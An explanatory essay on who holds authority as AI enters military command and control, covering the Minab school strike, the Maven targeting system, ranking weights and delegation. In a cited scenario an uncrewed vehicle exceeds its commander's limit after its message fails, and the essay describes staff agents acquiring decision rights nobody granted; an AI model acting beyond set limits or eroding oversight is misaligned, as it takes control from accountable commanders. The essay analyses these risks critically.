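# Who Holds Authority When AI Is Built into Military Command and Control

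## How military authority is organised and where AI enters

Military command and control is the system through which a state directs its armed forces, including who may give orders, to whom, and through what staff, networks and procedures. In most states, the right to give orders passes from a political leader through ministers and senior officers to the crew of a ship or aircraft. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence at many points in this chain to sort intelligence, propose targets, draft plans and steer some uncrewed vehicles. The legal right to decide has mostly stayed with the same people, but it is harder to establish whether they still determine what their forces do.

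A strike on the first day of the US war with Iran shows the difficulty. On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts are higher. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US records still classified the site as a Guard facility. Staff entered the site and other potential targets into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command platform, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. After the review that every target goes through, commanders approved it and a crew fired.

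Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*). Nothing published about Minab contradicts him, if a final decision means an approval. But officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that Maven had done in minutes much of the list-making that used to take staffs hours. Some Central Command personnel also expected the software to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

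Another account places more responsibility on the commanders. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites CNN's unnamed sources, who say that the targeting systems carried warnings about outdated records and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, for "expediency". Ignoring a warning is a more deliberate decision than assuming that a program would have given one. Some commanders may have ignored warnings while others assumed there would be one. As of September 2026, the Pentagon had not released its report.

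### Authority and control

Under the US Defense Department's definition of command and control, which NIST's *Command and Control* reproduces from a military dictionary, "a properly designated commander" holds authority over assigned forces and directs them to carry out a mission. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates command, which sets the intent and the initial conditions, from control, which modifies those conditions as the situation changes. Australian doctrine puts more stress on the person. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under this doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads.

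Command is the lawful authority to set aims and give orders to assigned forces, with responsibility for the result. Control is the means a commander uses to direct those forces and correct them as events change.

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between legal authority and effective control. Legal authority is the right to decide, as law or regulation assigns it. Effective control is the practical ability to determine, change or stop what forces do. An admiral who loses radio contact with a submarine still has full legal authority over it but no effective control. An analyst who leaves a building off a target list has some effective control over whether a missile hits it, despite having no authority to order or forbid the strike. Staffs, relays and advisers have always had some effective control. An AI system can also have a good deal of it, but it has no rank, legal responsibility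 or career to lose.

### The chain of command

In the United States, statute sets the upper part of the chain of command. Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions, which date from 1986, the chain runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the commander of a combatant command, unless the president directs otherwise. Only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services in one region or for one function; Central Command, which struck Minab, covers the Middle East. A combatant commander answers to the president and the secretary for the missions they assign. He may organise and employ the assigned forces as he considers necessary, set the chain of command within his command and assign functions to subordinate commanders. Orders then pass through successively smaller headquarters to the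 unit and the crew.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is outside this chain. The president may route communications through the chairman, and the secretary may give him the task of overseeing the combatant commands, but under the U.S. Code that task "does not confer any command authority". A person who relays every order and collects every report can easily come to shape both, and the clause addresses that old problem. Software now does much of the relaying and collecting, but these provisions have no equivalent clause for it. The provisions do require the secretary to ensure that a combatant commander has enough authority, direction and control to exercise "effective command", so Congress did not assume that the title alone would be enough.

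Other states arrange the top of the chain differently. In Britain the prime minister and cabinet exercise the Crown's power to commit forces. In Germany the defence minister holds command in peacetime, and armed deployments abroad need parliament's consent. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. Allies who fight together generally keep their national chains of command, which may not match how their AI systems are combined. Richard and colleagues sketch a coalition in which one AI system merges the outputs of several national systems, each under its own rules of engagement, while the decisions still go out through separate national commands.

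### Intent, advance permission and the loop

Chains of command also differ in how much the superior decides. Under mission command, superiors state the intent and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The commander's intent sets out the purpose of an operation, its method in outline and the desired end state, so a subordinate who loses contact can keep working towards that end state without new orders. Mission command goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO, the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand all say they follow it, though they apply it in considerably different ways.

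Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines. They argue that direct human oversight of every action sacrifices the speed that makes autonomous systems useful and fails when an enemy jams the link, so a machine should act within a commander's intent, as a subordinate would. The jamming argument is strong, but the analogy with a subordinate is weaker. By their own comparison of mission-command principles, risk acceptance carries over to machines, while understanding, intent, orders and initiative carry over only in some contexts. Mutual trust does not carry over, because a commander may trust a machine but the machine cannot trust the commander. Unlike a machine, a lieutenant who misreads the intent can also be held accountable through an inquiry or a court-martial, and knows this beforehand. The proposal rests on doctrine and an imagined scenario, not a field trial.

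Pre-delegation is narrower than mission command, which leaves the subordinate to find the means. It authorises a specific act in advance if stated conditions arise, as when a ship's captain has standing permission to shoot down a missile heading for the ship. The nearest equivalent for machines is the researcher Kate Devitt's idea of "advanced control directives", which Hepworth and colleagues describe. They define a set of well-bounded actions that an autonomous system may take across a range of scenarios. Devitt modelled them on the instructions that patients leave for their own medical care.

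Three further terms describe a person's role in a machine's action. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or interrupt the action. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The terms don't describe what the person knows or has time to find out. According to published accounts, humans were in the loop when the Minab strike was approved. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

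### Acting when ordered, and never otherwise

Any command system must ensure that forces act when they receive a proper order and never act without one. They must respond even when headquarters is under attack and the radio is failing, but a forged message, a technical fault or a junior officer's private judgement must never cause them to act. Writers on nuclear weapons call this the always/never problem, though it also applies to an artillery battery.

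Measures that help meet one demand usually make the other harder to meet. A second signature or a code that unlocks the weapon makes a wrongful launch less likely, but it also adds a step that can fail when the order is genuine. Pre-delegation lets a force act after losing contact with headquarters, but the force may also act when it has misread the conditions.

Those who promote military AI mostly appeal to the first demand. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that a system which cuts the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign and 13,000 within a month. Nine months in, the war was still going on. Steven Feldstein, a former US official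 whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The targeting systems do not address whether speed and scale lead to victory. In the terms above, the software sped up control but did not change the aims, which belong to command.

Minab does not fit neatly into either kind of failure. According to published accounts, the order came down the lawful chain of command and the missiles went where the crew sent them. The fault lay in the content of the order, since commanders who meant to hit a Guard facility hit a school. A proper order must therefore come from a valid source and rest on facts that the person giving it would still accept after they were checked. Software now selects and arranges many of those facts.

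### Three kinds of use

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates treat military AI as one thing, so objections to one system are applied to others where they may not hold. The question of who holds authority needs to be considered separately for three kinds of use.

Decision-support systems process data and offer assessments, rankings or courses of action to a person who decides. Armed forces have had them since the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees; current ones learn patterns from large datasets. Such a system first parses raw intelligence and builds a picture of the situation, then generates, evaluates and ranks possible courses of action. Maven, which does much of this, combines more than 150 data inputs. In a Pentagon demonstration that Newsmax describes, it turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighed the available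 weapons and presented a commander with options. One of its uses is target nomination, which means proposing a person, object or place as a target before anyone approves a strike.

The person at the end can refuse every option, but Wood and colleagues point out that the way a system frames a choice affects how people judge it. They add that such systems may aggravate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Palantir says users of another of its products, MetaConstellation, can write rules that trigger automatic notifications. Whoever writes such a rule also helps decide what the commander hears about, probably without thinking of it as a command decision.

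AI agents in staff work go further, planning and carrying out a series of steps with tools, without approval of each step. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues describe how such a planning agent might work. After a commander supplies a campaign objective, the agent assigns parts of the problem to subordinate agents, one for supplies, one for strike options and one for intelligence collection, and combines their results into complete courses of action. When the weather changes or the enemy moves, it reorders its priorities and revises the options without being asked. It also keeps its planning history, so options from an earlier session influence later ones.

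Staff officers used to make most of those choices, and each involves what organisation theorists call decision rights, meaning who may decide what. An agent that picks its own sources determines what information the commander can reason from. One that passes work between subordinate agents replaces conversations between officers in which somebody might have objected. Richard and colleagues conclude that agents shift decision rights, patterns of interaction and the distribution of information together, "often without an explicit organizational decision to do so". They derive this from the properties of agents and published test practice, informed by a dozen interviews, and acknowledge that nobody has tested it empirically. The mechanism is still plausible, because even an agent that does exactly what its buyers wanted will produce the shift.

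The third kind is autonomous platforms, which are aircraft, vehicles, vessels and munitions that sense and act on their own for some or all of a mission. AI may only guide a drone over the last stretch after its link drops, or it may control a whole engagement or coordinate a swarm. People can lose effective control of these platforms completely, because no one may be able to reach them for hours or days. This loss is also easier to see, because an identifiable person has to delegate by sending the platform out and setting its limits.

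So decision support and staff agents can most easily shift control without any change in the law. The officer who had the right to approve a strike still has it after the software is introduced, and no regulation needs amending when a ranked list replaces debate among the staff. Under the same law, a platform can also act faster than its operator can follow, but a commander must first release it.

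### Who might hold effective control

There are five candidates for who holds authority, and Minab gives some evidence on each. Political leaders set the pace. They also removed a check when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. No member of that team reviewed the site, though it is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

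A staff analyst noticed the crucial changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main target database, so the information could not reach the target list. The operators, meaning the officers who approve a strike and the crews who carry it out, come last and can still halt it. How much they can find out before acting depends on what the earlier stages pass on.

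Maven gave no order, but it produced the recommendation from a false record. Some of the people around it believed it had done a check that it may never have done.

Employees of the supplier, Palantir, some of them former senior officers, work inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that, after the strike, the company built a function into Maven that re-reviews the underlying intelligence and flags factors that would disqualify a target. The function has already caught some anomalies.

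## The path of a decision through a joint command network

Maven, which listed the Minab school among the first day's recommended targets, is part of a larger American effort to put the sensors, headquarters and weapons of every service on one data network. The Pentagon calls this effort joint all-domain command and control, or JADC2. In 2023 it changed the name to CJADC2, adding "combined" to mean that allies are included.

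### The problem and the state of the network

In a typical US operations centre, data come in from many systems on many screens, and analysts copy what they need by hand into another system. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls this "swivel chair" analysis. The copying is slow and leaves the data scattered, so AI tools cannot use them together. Much of the problem arose because the services bought equipment such as aircraft and radars to perform well individually and cared less whether it could exchange data. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) gives the example of the F-22 and F-35, two American fighters that have needed a U-2 spy plane with special communications equipment to connect them.

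McGiffin, an Army captain, divides any such network into sensors, communicators, processors, a decider and effectors, which carry out the decision. A tank has all of these inside one hull. JADC2 would spread them over the whole force, so that one platform could find a target and a better-placed one could attack it. That would be a military gain, but it would also separate the decider from the evidence. A tank commander can look through the sight, while a commander in a distant headquarters works from what the processors pass on.

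The Pentagon set out the goals in 2019 and chartered a team to coordinate the work in January 2020. The early slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that this idea is now largely seen as unrealistic and unhelpful. *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) reported the next milestone, a "minimum viable capability", meaning a first version good enough to use. In October 2024, a requirements document listed twelve functions for systems in the network. Most concern sharing data, tracking targets and coordinating plans, but one is to "generate relevant courses of action and select optimal courses", and another includes managing authorities such as rules of engagement. GAO's summary of the document leaves unclear whether the software selects the course of action or helps a person select it.

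No finished joint network exists in late 2026. The Air Force, Army and Navy each have their own programme, and several combatant commands have built separate systems. GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding spending on these efforts or measuring progress, and that officials at several commands could not explain how their projects fitted the plan. GAO made three recommendations and still listed all of them as open in July 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

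Maven and the Army's new battlefield command system have advanced faster than the joint network as a whole. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, in its 2027 budget. The Army is replacing its older battlefield command software. Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) reports that on 30 September the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to move the new system from experiments into use. The first large user will be I Corps, which will test the network harder than an exercise in Colorado did because its units in the Indo-Pacific may be thousands of miles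 apart on poor connections.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use computer vision to search drone video, which analysts were watching for sixteen hours a day. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. The project produced the Maven Smart System. Palantir integrates the platform's software, and other firms supply many of the components. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) counts at least 21 companies that helped to develop the system with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

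All the US combatant commands now use Maven, as do the Joint Staff, parts of the intelligence community and some NATO allies. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users, including the president (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, implies about 80,000 users by extending Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Stanley's count is probably better, because his office runs the system. The ceiling on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025. By September 2026 the Pentagon was extending Maven to logistics, supply chains and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

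Stanley demonstrated Maven in March 2026. He said staff had previously worked in "about eight or nine systems" and "humans were literally moving detections left and right" between them. Maven combines that work in one system. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video of the demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial", so it is better evidence of how Maven is meant to work than of how staffs use it in war (DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026)).

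Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that before these tools staffs spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Consolidation should leave more time for analysis, but commanders can also use the time saved to handle more targets with fewer people. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that drew on more than 2,000. Army leaders hope units will be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but its figures measure speed and staffing. The size of the speed gain is also uncertain. Stanley's testimony describes targeting as shrinking "from days into seconds" in one passage and "from weeks to hours" in another, though the two phrases may cover different parts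 of the work.

### One target, from sensor to strike

A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists the six phases of the targeting cycle in US doctrine: the commander's objectives, target development and prioritisation, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. The commander sets the objectives in the first phase and decides in the fourth, and most of the sorting of targets happens in between. An invented target, a truck-mounted missile launcher parked beside a warehouse, illustrates how this sorting works.

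A drone films the road because a staff officer sent it there to answer one of the commander's questions. It records hours of video, while other sensors collect radar returns and intercepted signals. The sensors miss anything outside their coverage, and much of what they did record used to go unreviewed. CSIS reports that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage.

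Software then combines these feeds on one map and links those that seem to come from the same object. Engineers and data staff connect the sources, and somebody has to decide which record to use when two conflict. Stanley told Congress that his teams had added new signals-intelligence sources and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Such speed is useful in a war, but it leaves little time to learn how far to trust a source. Information in an unconnected system, such as the analyst's notes on Minab, never reaches the map. Maven can also restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or clearance, so two officers discussing the same launcher may see different evidence.

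In the next step, detection, a computer-vision model compares shapes in the imagery with patterns from its training examples, assigns each candidate a class, such as launcher or lorry, and scores how well it fits. Detectors of this kind show the user only candidates that score above a set threshold, which Maven marks with a yellow box. Analysts then confirm or reject each label, but they usually don't look at candidates below the threshold, so human checking at this step catches false alarms much better than misses. A lower threshold would reveal more real launchers, but also more lorries mistaken for launchers, which take up analysts' time. Users can sometimes tell that a model is doing badly. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had got worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

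The launcher is still only a detection. In Stanley's demonstration, detections moved from the map into a workflow, where a detection can become a target nomination on a ranked list. Staffs ranked nominations long before AI. Under an old U.S. Army manual, *FM 6-20-10*, an intelligence centre consolidated the proposals according to the commander's guidance. A fires coordinator then removed duplicates, made recommendations for the operations staff to review and produced a prioritised list. Commanders have therefore never seen every proposal, but the manual named the office responsible for each cut, and a commander could ask the officer there why a target had been removed. When software does the ranking, part of the answer is in a formula that the officer on duty may not have written.

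Maven proposes and ranks aircraft and other forces that could strike the launcher. In public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then selects one. The user has to know anything these criteria leave out, such as how many missiles of that type the force will need next month. Stanley said in September that the Iran war had shown the need for a better way to plan against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

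The staff also check the location against the no-strike list, a register of protected places, and estimate the harm to civilians. A course syllabus that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) issued in August has students use casualty worksheets, tables of each weapon's effects radius and dedicated software. Military lawyers advise on whether the attack would be lawful. The staff and lawyers produce a harm estimate and a legal opinion, and their work may lead to the choice of a smaller weapon. By now, the warehouse may be represented by a single figure for the people expected inside, with no mention of the doubts of the analyst who supplied it. The Pentagon has released an earlier version of the rules, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015), but the version that replaced it is classified, so outsiders cannot easily check the method.

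The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, receives the nomination, the proposed weapon, the estimate and the legal advice. He can approve, refuse or ask for more information. According to Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the law makes commanders responsible for the decision but does not explicitly limit where in this chain armed forces may use AI. The commander's power at this point is largely a veto. He can stop a strike on the launcher, but he cannot approve one on a second launcher that fell below the threshold, and he has no particular reason to ask about it.

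After the strike, analysts examine new imagery to judge the damage. Maven stores their assessments, which may lead to another attack. A burnt-out vehicle is easy to see in overhead imagery, but people under a collapsed roof are hard to see. The imagery also gives little indication of whether a destroyed building belonged on the target list.

### Settings as command decisions

Several of these steps depend on choices people made days or months before the launcher appeared. A commander who would rather chase false alarms than miss a launcher is deciding which risk to accept. An engineer who lowers a detection threshold makes the same decision, perhaps to improve a test result.

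No-strike lists at least have an acknowledged owner. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body, designates the protected entities. Germany attached a reservation pointing out that an entity may be listed for policy reasons, so attacking it does not always break the law. A staff member who deletes an entry, or fails to add one, may therefore undo a political decision without knowing it.

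The United States once had an explicit number of this kind, the non-combatant cut-off value. If a strike was expected to cause more civilian casualties than this number, it needed approval from a higher level. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon has dropped the value and counts this among the lessons of its campaign against Islamic State. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected in Defense Daily that without such a value, nothing forces a conversation about acceptable casualties. The Pentagon maintains that its estimation process is rigorous. Officers may also come to treat a cut-off as an allowance. But Holewinski's point applies to software settings too, because commanders seldom argue over a number in a configuration file the way they do over one they have to set themselves.

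Ranking weights are probably the least visible of these settings. Suppose a headquarters has six possible targets. Staff score each out of ten for military value, for certainty of identification and for urgency, meaning how soon the chance to strike will pass. The software calculates

priority = value + certainty + *w* × urgency

and shows the commander the three highest. His approval rule stays the same throughout: he approves any target that has passed legal review and has a certainty of at least 6. All six would qualify.

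| Target | Value | Certainty | Urgency | Priority if *w* = 0.5 | Priority if *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command bunker | 9 | 9 | 1 | 18.5 | 19.5 |
| Missile launcher | 8 | 6 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Bridge | 8 | 9 | 1 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| Fuel depot | 7 | 9 | 1 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Radar van | 6 | 6 | 7 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Supply convoy | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14.5 | 23.5 |

With *w* at 0.5, the commander sees the bunker, the launcher and the bridge, and approves all three. An engineer then raises *w* to 1.5 because users complain that mobile targets keep escaping. Now the commander sees the launcher, the convoy and the radar van, and approves those. He no longer sees the bunker, the most valuable target, so it survives although nobody decided to spare it. He has applied the same rule with the same care both times, but the average value of his targets has fallen from 8.3 to 6 and their average certainty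 from 8 to 6.

The selection changes in jumps as *w* rises. The same three targets appear until *w* passes about 0.83, when the radar van replaces the bridge. Just above 1, the convoy replaces the bunker. A tester who tried only 0.5 and 0.8 might conclude that the setting hardly matters. The effect of *w* also depends on other settings. If someone had already set a minimum certainty of 7, that limit would have removed the launcher, the van and the convoy before the ranking, and *w* would have made no difference to the selection.

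The commander might have wanted the higher weight, but in the example he neither ordered it nor told a subordinate to choose a weight. Either would have been an ordinary use of command.

It is hard to establish how closely this matches practice, because Probasco deliberately omits operational details of Maven and public demonstrations do not show who may change its settings. Her account does show that officers had real influence over the design. An artillery colonel, Joe O'Callaghan, set goals for the developers, and users can choose which algorithms process their data. His superior, General Erik Kurilla, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, so the developers were free to change course and knew what to optimise. Most later users have had no part in the design. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, describes plans for a standardised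 eight-hour operator course, which leaves little time to teach the effects of a threshold.

Staff officers have long turned vague guidance into ranked lists, with biases that nobody wrote down. A formula is easier to inspect than an officer's judgment, and a staff can run it with different weights and compare the results. But an officer's misjudgment usually affects only the lists that officer handles, while a bad weight affects every list that uses it until someone notices. So the formula is an improvement only if someone inspects it and tells the commander what they find.

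*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish defence officials, recommends that commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet their legal duties. If the system ranks targets, a commander would also need to know the current weights, who last changed them and which targets just missed the list. Feinberg promises in his memo that Maven's new status will "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". Those lines could lead to a programme office in Washington, and a commander in the field might still not know who chose the value of *w*.

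## Whether authority moves up, down or into the software

A joint network may shift authority over many decisions at once, whereas an engineer who changes a ranking weight shifts it over only one. People who study military command disagree about where that authority will go. Some expect senior commanders to take decisions back from small units, because they can now see what those units see. Others expect units that lose contact to plan for themselves, using AI they carry with them. A more recent argument is that AI agents working in a staff acquire decision rights that nobody granted them.

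### Three dimensions of command

The best-known model of military decisions is the OODA loop of the American air force officer John Boyd. A commander observes, orients, decides and acts, and gains an advantage by doing so faster than the enemy. As Richard and colleagues point out, the loop describes a single decision-maker and leaves out who may authorise what and how levels of headquarters interact. To include these, they draw on *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006), which describes any command arrangement along three dimensions.

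The allocation of decision rights describes who may decide what. A decision right belongs to whoever others accept as the authority on a particular choice in particular circumstances. That acceptance may come from law or regulation, but also from practice, role, merit or force of personality. Patterns of interaction describe who communicates with whom, and how well. A shared digital map, for example, allows a richer exchange than a bad radio link. The distribution of information describes who knows what.

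Two invented brigades, each defending a stretch of river, show the contrast:

| | Centralised brigade | Decentralised brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | The brigade commander approves every company's moves and all artillery fire | Company commanders move and call for fire within the brigade commander's intent |
| Patterns of interaction | Reports go up and orders come down | Companies also talk directly to each other and to the artillery |
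| Distribution of information | Headquarters has the whole picture and each company has its own part | Every company sees the whole picture |

Real forces fall between the two extremes. Stalin and Hitler supposedly held every decision right, but Alberts and Hayes doubt that either could personally control everything all the time. Their earlier work identified at least six successful twentieth-century approaches, all well inside the extremes. A single force can also use one approach for logistics and another for combat, and can change its approach when a crisis becomes a war.

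The three dimensions affect each other. The allocation of decision rights has the most influence on the other two, but events can change it. A company commander who drives into an ambush will react first and tell headquarters afterwards, thereby taking a decision right that the plan gave to someone else. For this reason, Alberts and Hayes want to classify a force by how it actually operates, which may differ from its doctrine. They also count a choice as a decision even if the person is unaware of making it.

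### Direction from above

McGiffin gives a historical reason to expect authority to move up. Commanders delegated because they were too far from the fighting to follow it. If sensors and AI give headquarters a timely and accurate picture, they have less reason to delegate. He adds that autonomous platforms may begin to replace subordinate units, which would also shift command back up the chain. In the centralised brigade, a general could watch a company's drone feed and send one of its platoons to a ford, taking that decision away from a company commander who is still formally in charge.

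His evidence from practice comes from the first months of COVID-19, when General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, said near-live data and machine analysis gave him "decision superiority". But unlike a wartime enemy, the virus did not jam his communications links or feed him false reports, so the episode is weak evidence about war.

The same technology has also led people to predict the opposite. Alberts and Hayes expected that units with a shared picture would coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders, which they call self-synchronisation. Even McGiffin writes that tactical headquarters will need more freedom than mission command normally permits. This is consistent with the rest of his argument if the headquarters in the middle lose authority to those above and below them, and he does call those layers "extraneous and cumbersome". But Alberts and Hayes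 say that middle levels turn general guidance into orders that units can follow, monitor what happens and check that subordinates have understood. A general who bypasses them would have to do that work himself or leave it to software.

He would also run out of time. If ninety companies each need one decision an hour, he has 40 seconds for each. With a shared picture he can therefore direct any one company, but he can't direct all ninety. Authority probably moves up for the few units he is watching, which will often be the ones in trouble or in the news. For the rest, he must either delegate or let a program choose which decisions reach him.

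### Units that must plan for themselves

The case for moving authority down starts with the enemy's ability to disrupt command. Galey (2026), in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, argues that after three decades in largely permissive conditions, the United States faces adversaries organised to disrupt the information, communications and decision-making its forces depend on. Galey is a US Air Force major writing for the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank. A force that waits for the general's instructions will stall if the enemy cuts his drone feed.

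How much this matters depends on how often the link works. Suppose a distant commander with the full picture chooses correctly 90 percent of the time, a local commander does so 70 percent of the time, and the link is up for a share *p* of decisions. If units do nothing without orders, central direction gets 0.9*p* of decisions right, so it beats full delegation only if *p* is above about 0.78.

An obvious improvement is to direct units centrally while the link is up and let them decide when it is down. The force then gets

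0.9*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*)

of its decisions right, which is better than 0.7 whenever the link works at all. But officers who seldom decide anything are likely to get worse at it. If their success rate during an outage falls to 40 percent, the mixed arrangement beats full delegation only when *p* is above 0.6. The figures are invented, but the case for central direction does depend on how often an enemy will cut the link and how well subordinates will decide after months of following detailed orders. A peacetime demonstration on a good network measures neither.

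Local AI, meaning planning software that runs on a vehicle or laptop without a distant data centre, could raise the success rate during an outage. It would also make central direction safer the rest of the time, since a general who trusts the fallback can keep more decisions for himself while the link works. The software also reflects the preferences its designers and headquarters built into it. A lieutenant who follows its plan while out of contact with his superiors is still partly under their direction, which is closer to pre-delegation than to mission command.

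According to Alberts and Hayes, wide delegation works when people understand the intent, know which courses of action suit which circumstances, trust each other and are highly competent. Special forces teams meet these conditions by planning in detail and rehearsing a mission several times. Nelson's captains knew their own ships and the enemy's tactics, and met several times before Trafalgar to discuss the battle plan. A planning tool might supply the courses of action, but it would do less to build trust and could weaken competence if officers rely on it too much.

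### Whether a machine can act on intent

Some proposals go further and treat the machine itself as the subordinate. The usual objection is that mission command depends on understanding intent, which machines do not. Robert Bunker raised a version of this objection in a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, which Hepworth and colleagues take as their starting point. He thought that understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only partly to machines, because the confusion of battle limits how well a machine can interpret its situation.

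Hepworth and colleagues reply by redefining the human role. Under "meaningful human control", the more common term in debates on autonomous weapons, a trained operator oversees the system directly and has the means and time to intervene. Under "meaningful human command", the commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine chooses the method. They argue that the machine needs only a working model of the objectives and constraints, rather than a human understanding of the mission, as long as the commander has good reason to rely on it within set limits. On this basis they change all four of Bunker's mixed verdicts to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative.

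They support the change with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot reach him, and the commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to take him to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the middle one for speed and concealment. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent, and reports this. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends the commander a message, detects that the message has not got through and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it.

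The detour adds less than three minutes to a 40-minute journey, and most people would have made the same choice. But the commander had set the limit, and in the story he never says that it lapses when the radio fails. A failsafe mode relaxes it, so in Alberts and Hayes's terms, whoever designed that mode held the effective right to exceed the commander's limit.

Numerical limits can also fail to capture what the commander meant. If the vehicle compares each change with its latest estimate, it could slow down three times by 3 percent without ever passing the 5 percent limit, even though the journey would take over 9 percent longer. A human driver would probably realise after the second delay that the commander would want to know. A better rule would fix this case, but only if somebody anticipated it.

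The casualty in the story also remains stable throughout, so the hardest test never arises. If he began to die halfway, a medic driving the vehicle would know that concealment no longer came first, regardless of the order. Mission command matters most when orders no longer fit the situation, and the story gives no evidence that a machine would recognise when that happens. The reply is more convincing for jobs whose purpose a commander can state almost completely in advance, such as moving supplies between two points.

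Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that people may misread a machine's behaviour as well. They imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant. The soldiers think it has bonded with him, but a quirk of its training makes it favour familiar data. A platoon that believes its vehicle is loyal may give it tasks nobody has tested it for.

### How an agent acquires decision rights

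An uncrewed vehicle receives its mission from a commander. Richard and colleagues argue that when AI agents work in a headquarters, by contrast, decision rights can move without anyone ordering it, because the agents choose sources and take over exchanges between officers. The agents' lasting memory can move these rights further, since it gives officers context that earlier shifts could not have passed on.

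In one scenario, a system maintains the shared picture for a group of warships. It decides where the picture has gaps and queries the radars, aircraft or submarine sensors that seem most likely to fill them. When the watch changes, the relieving officer inherits a picture that mixes the system's inferences with actual observations without marking which is which, so he may mistake an old guess for a sighting.

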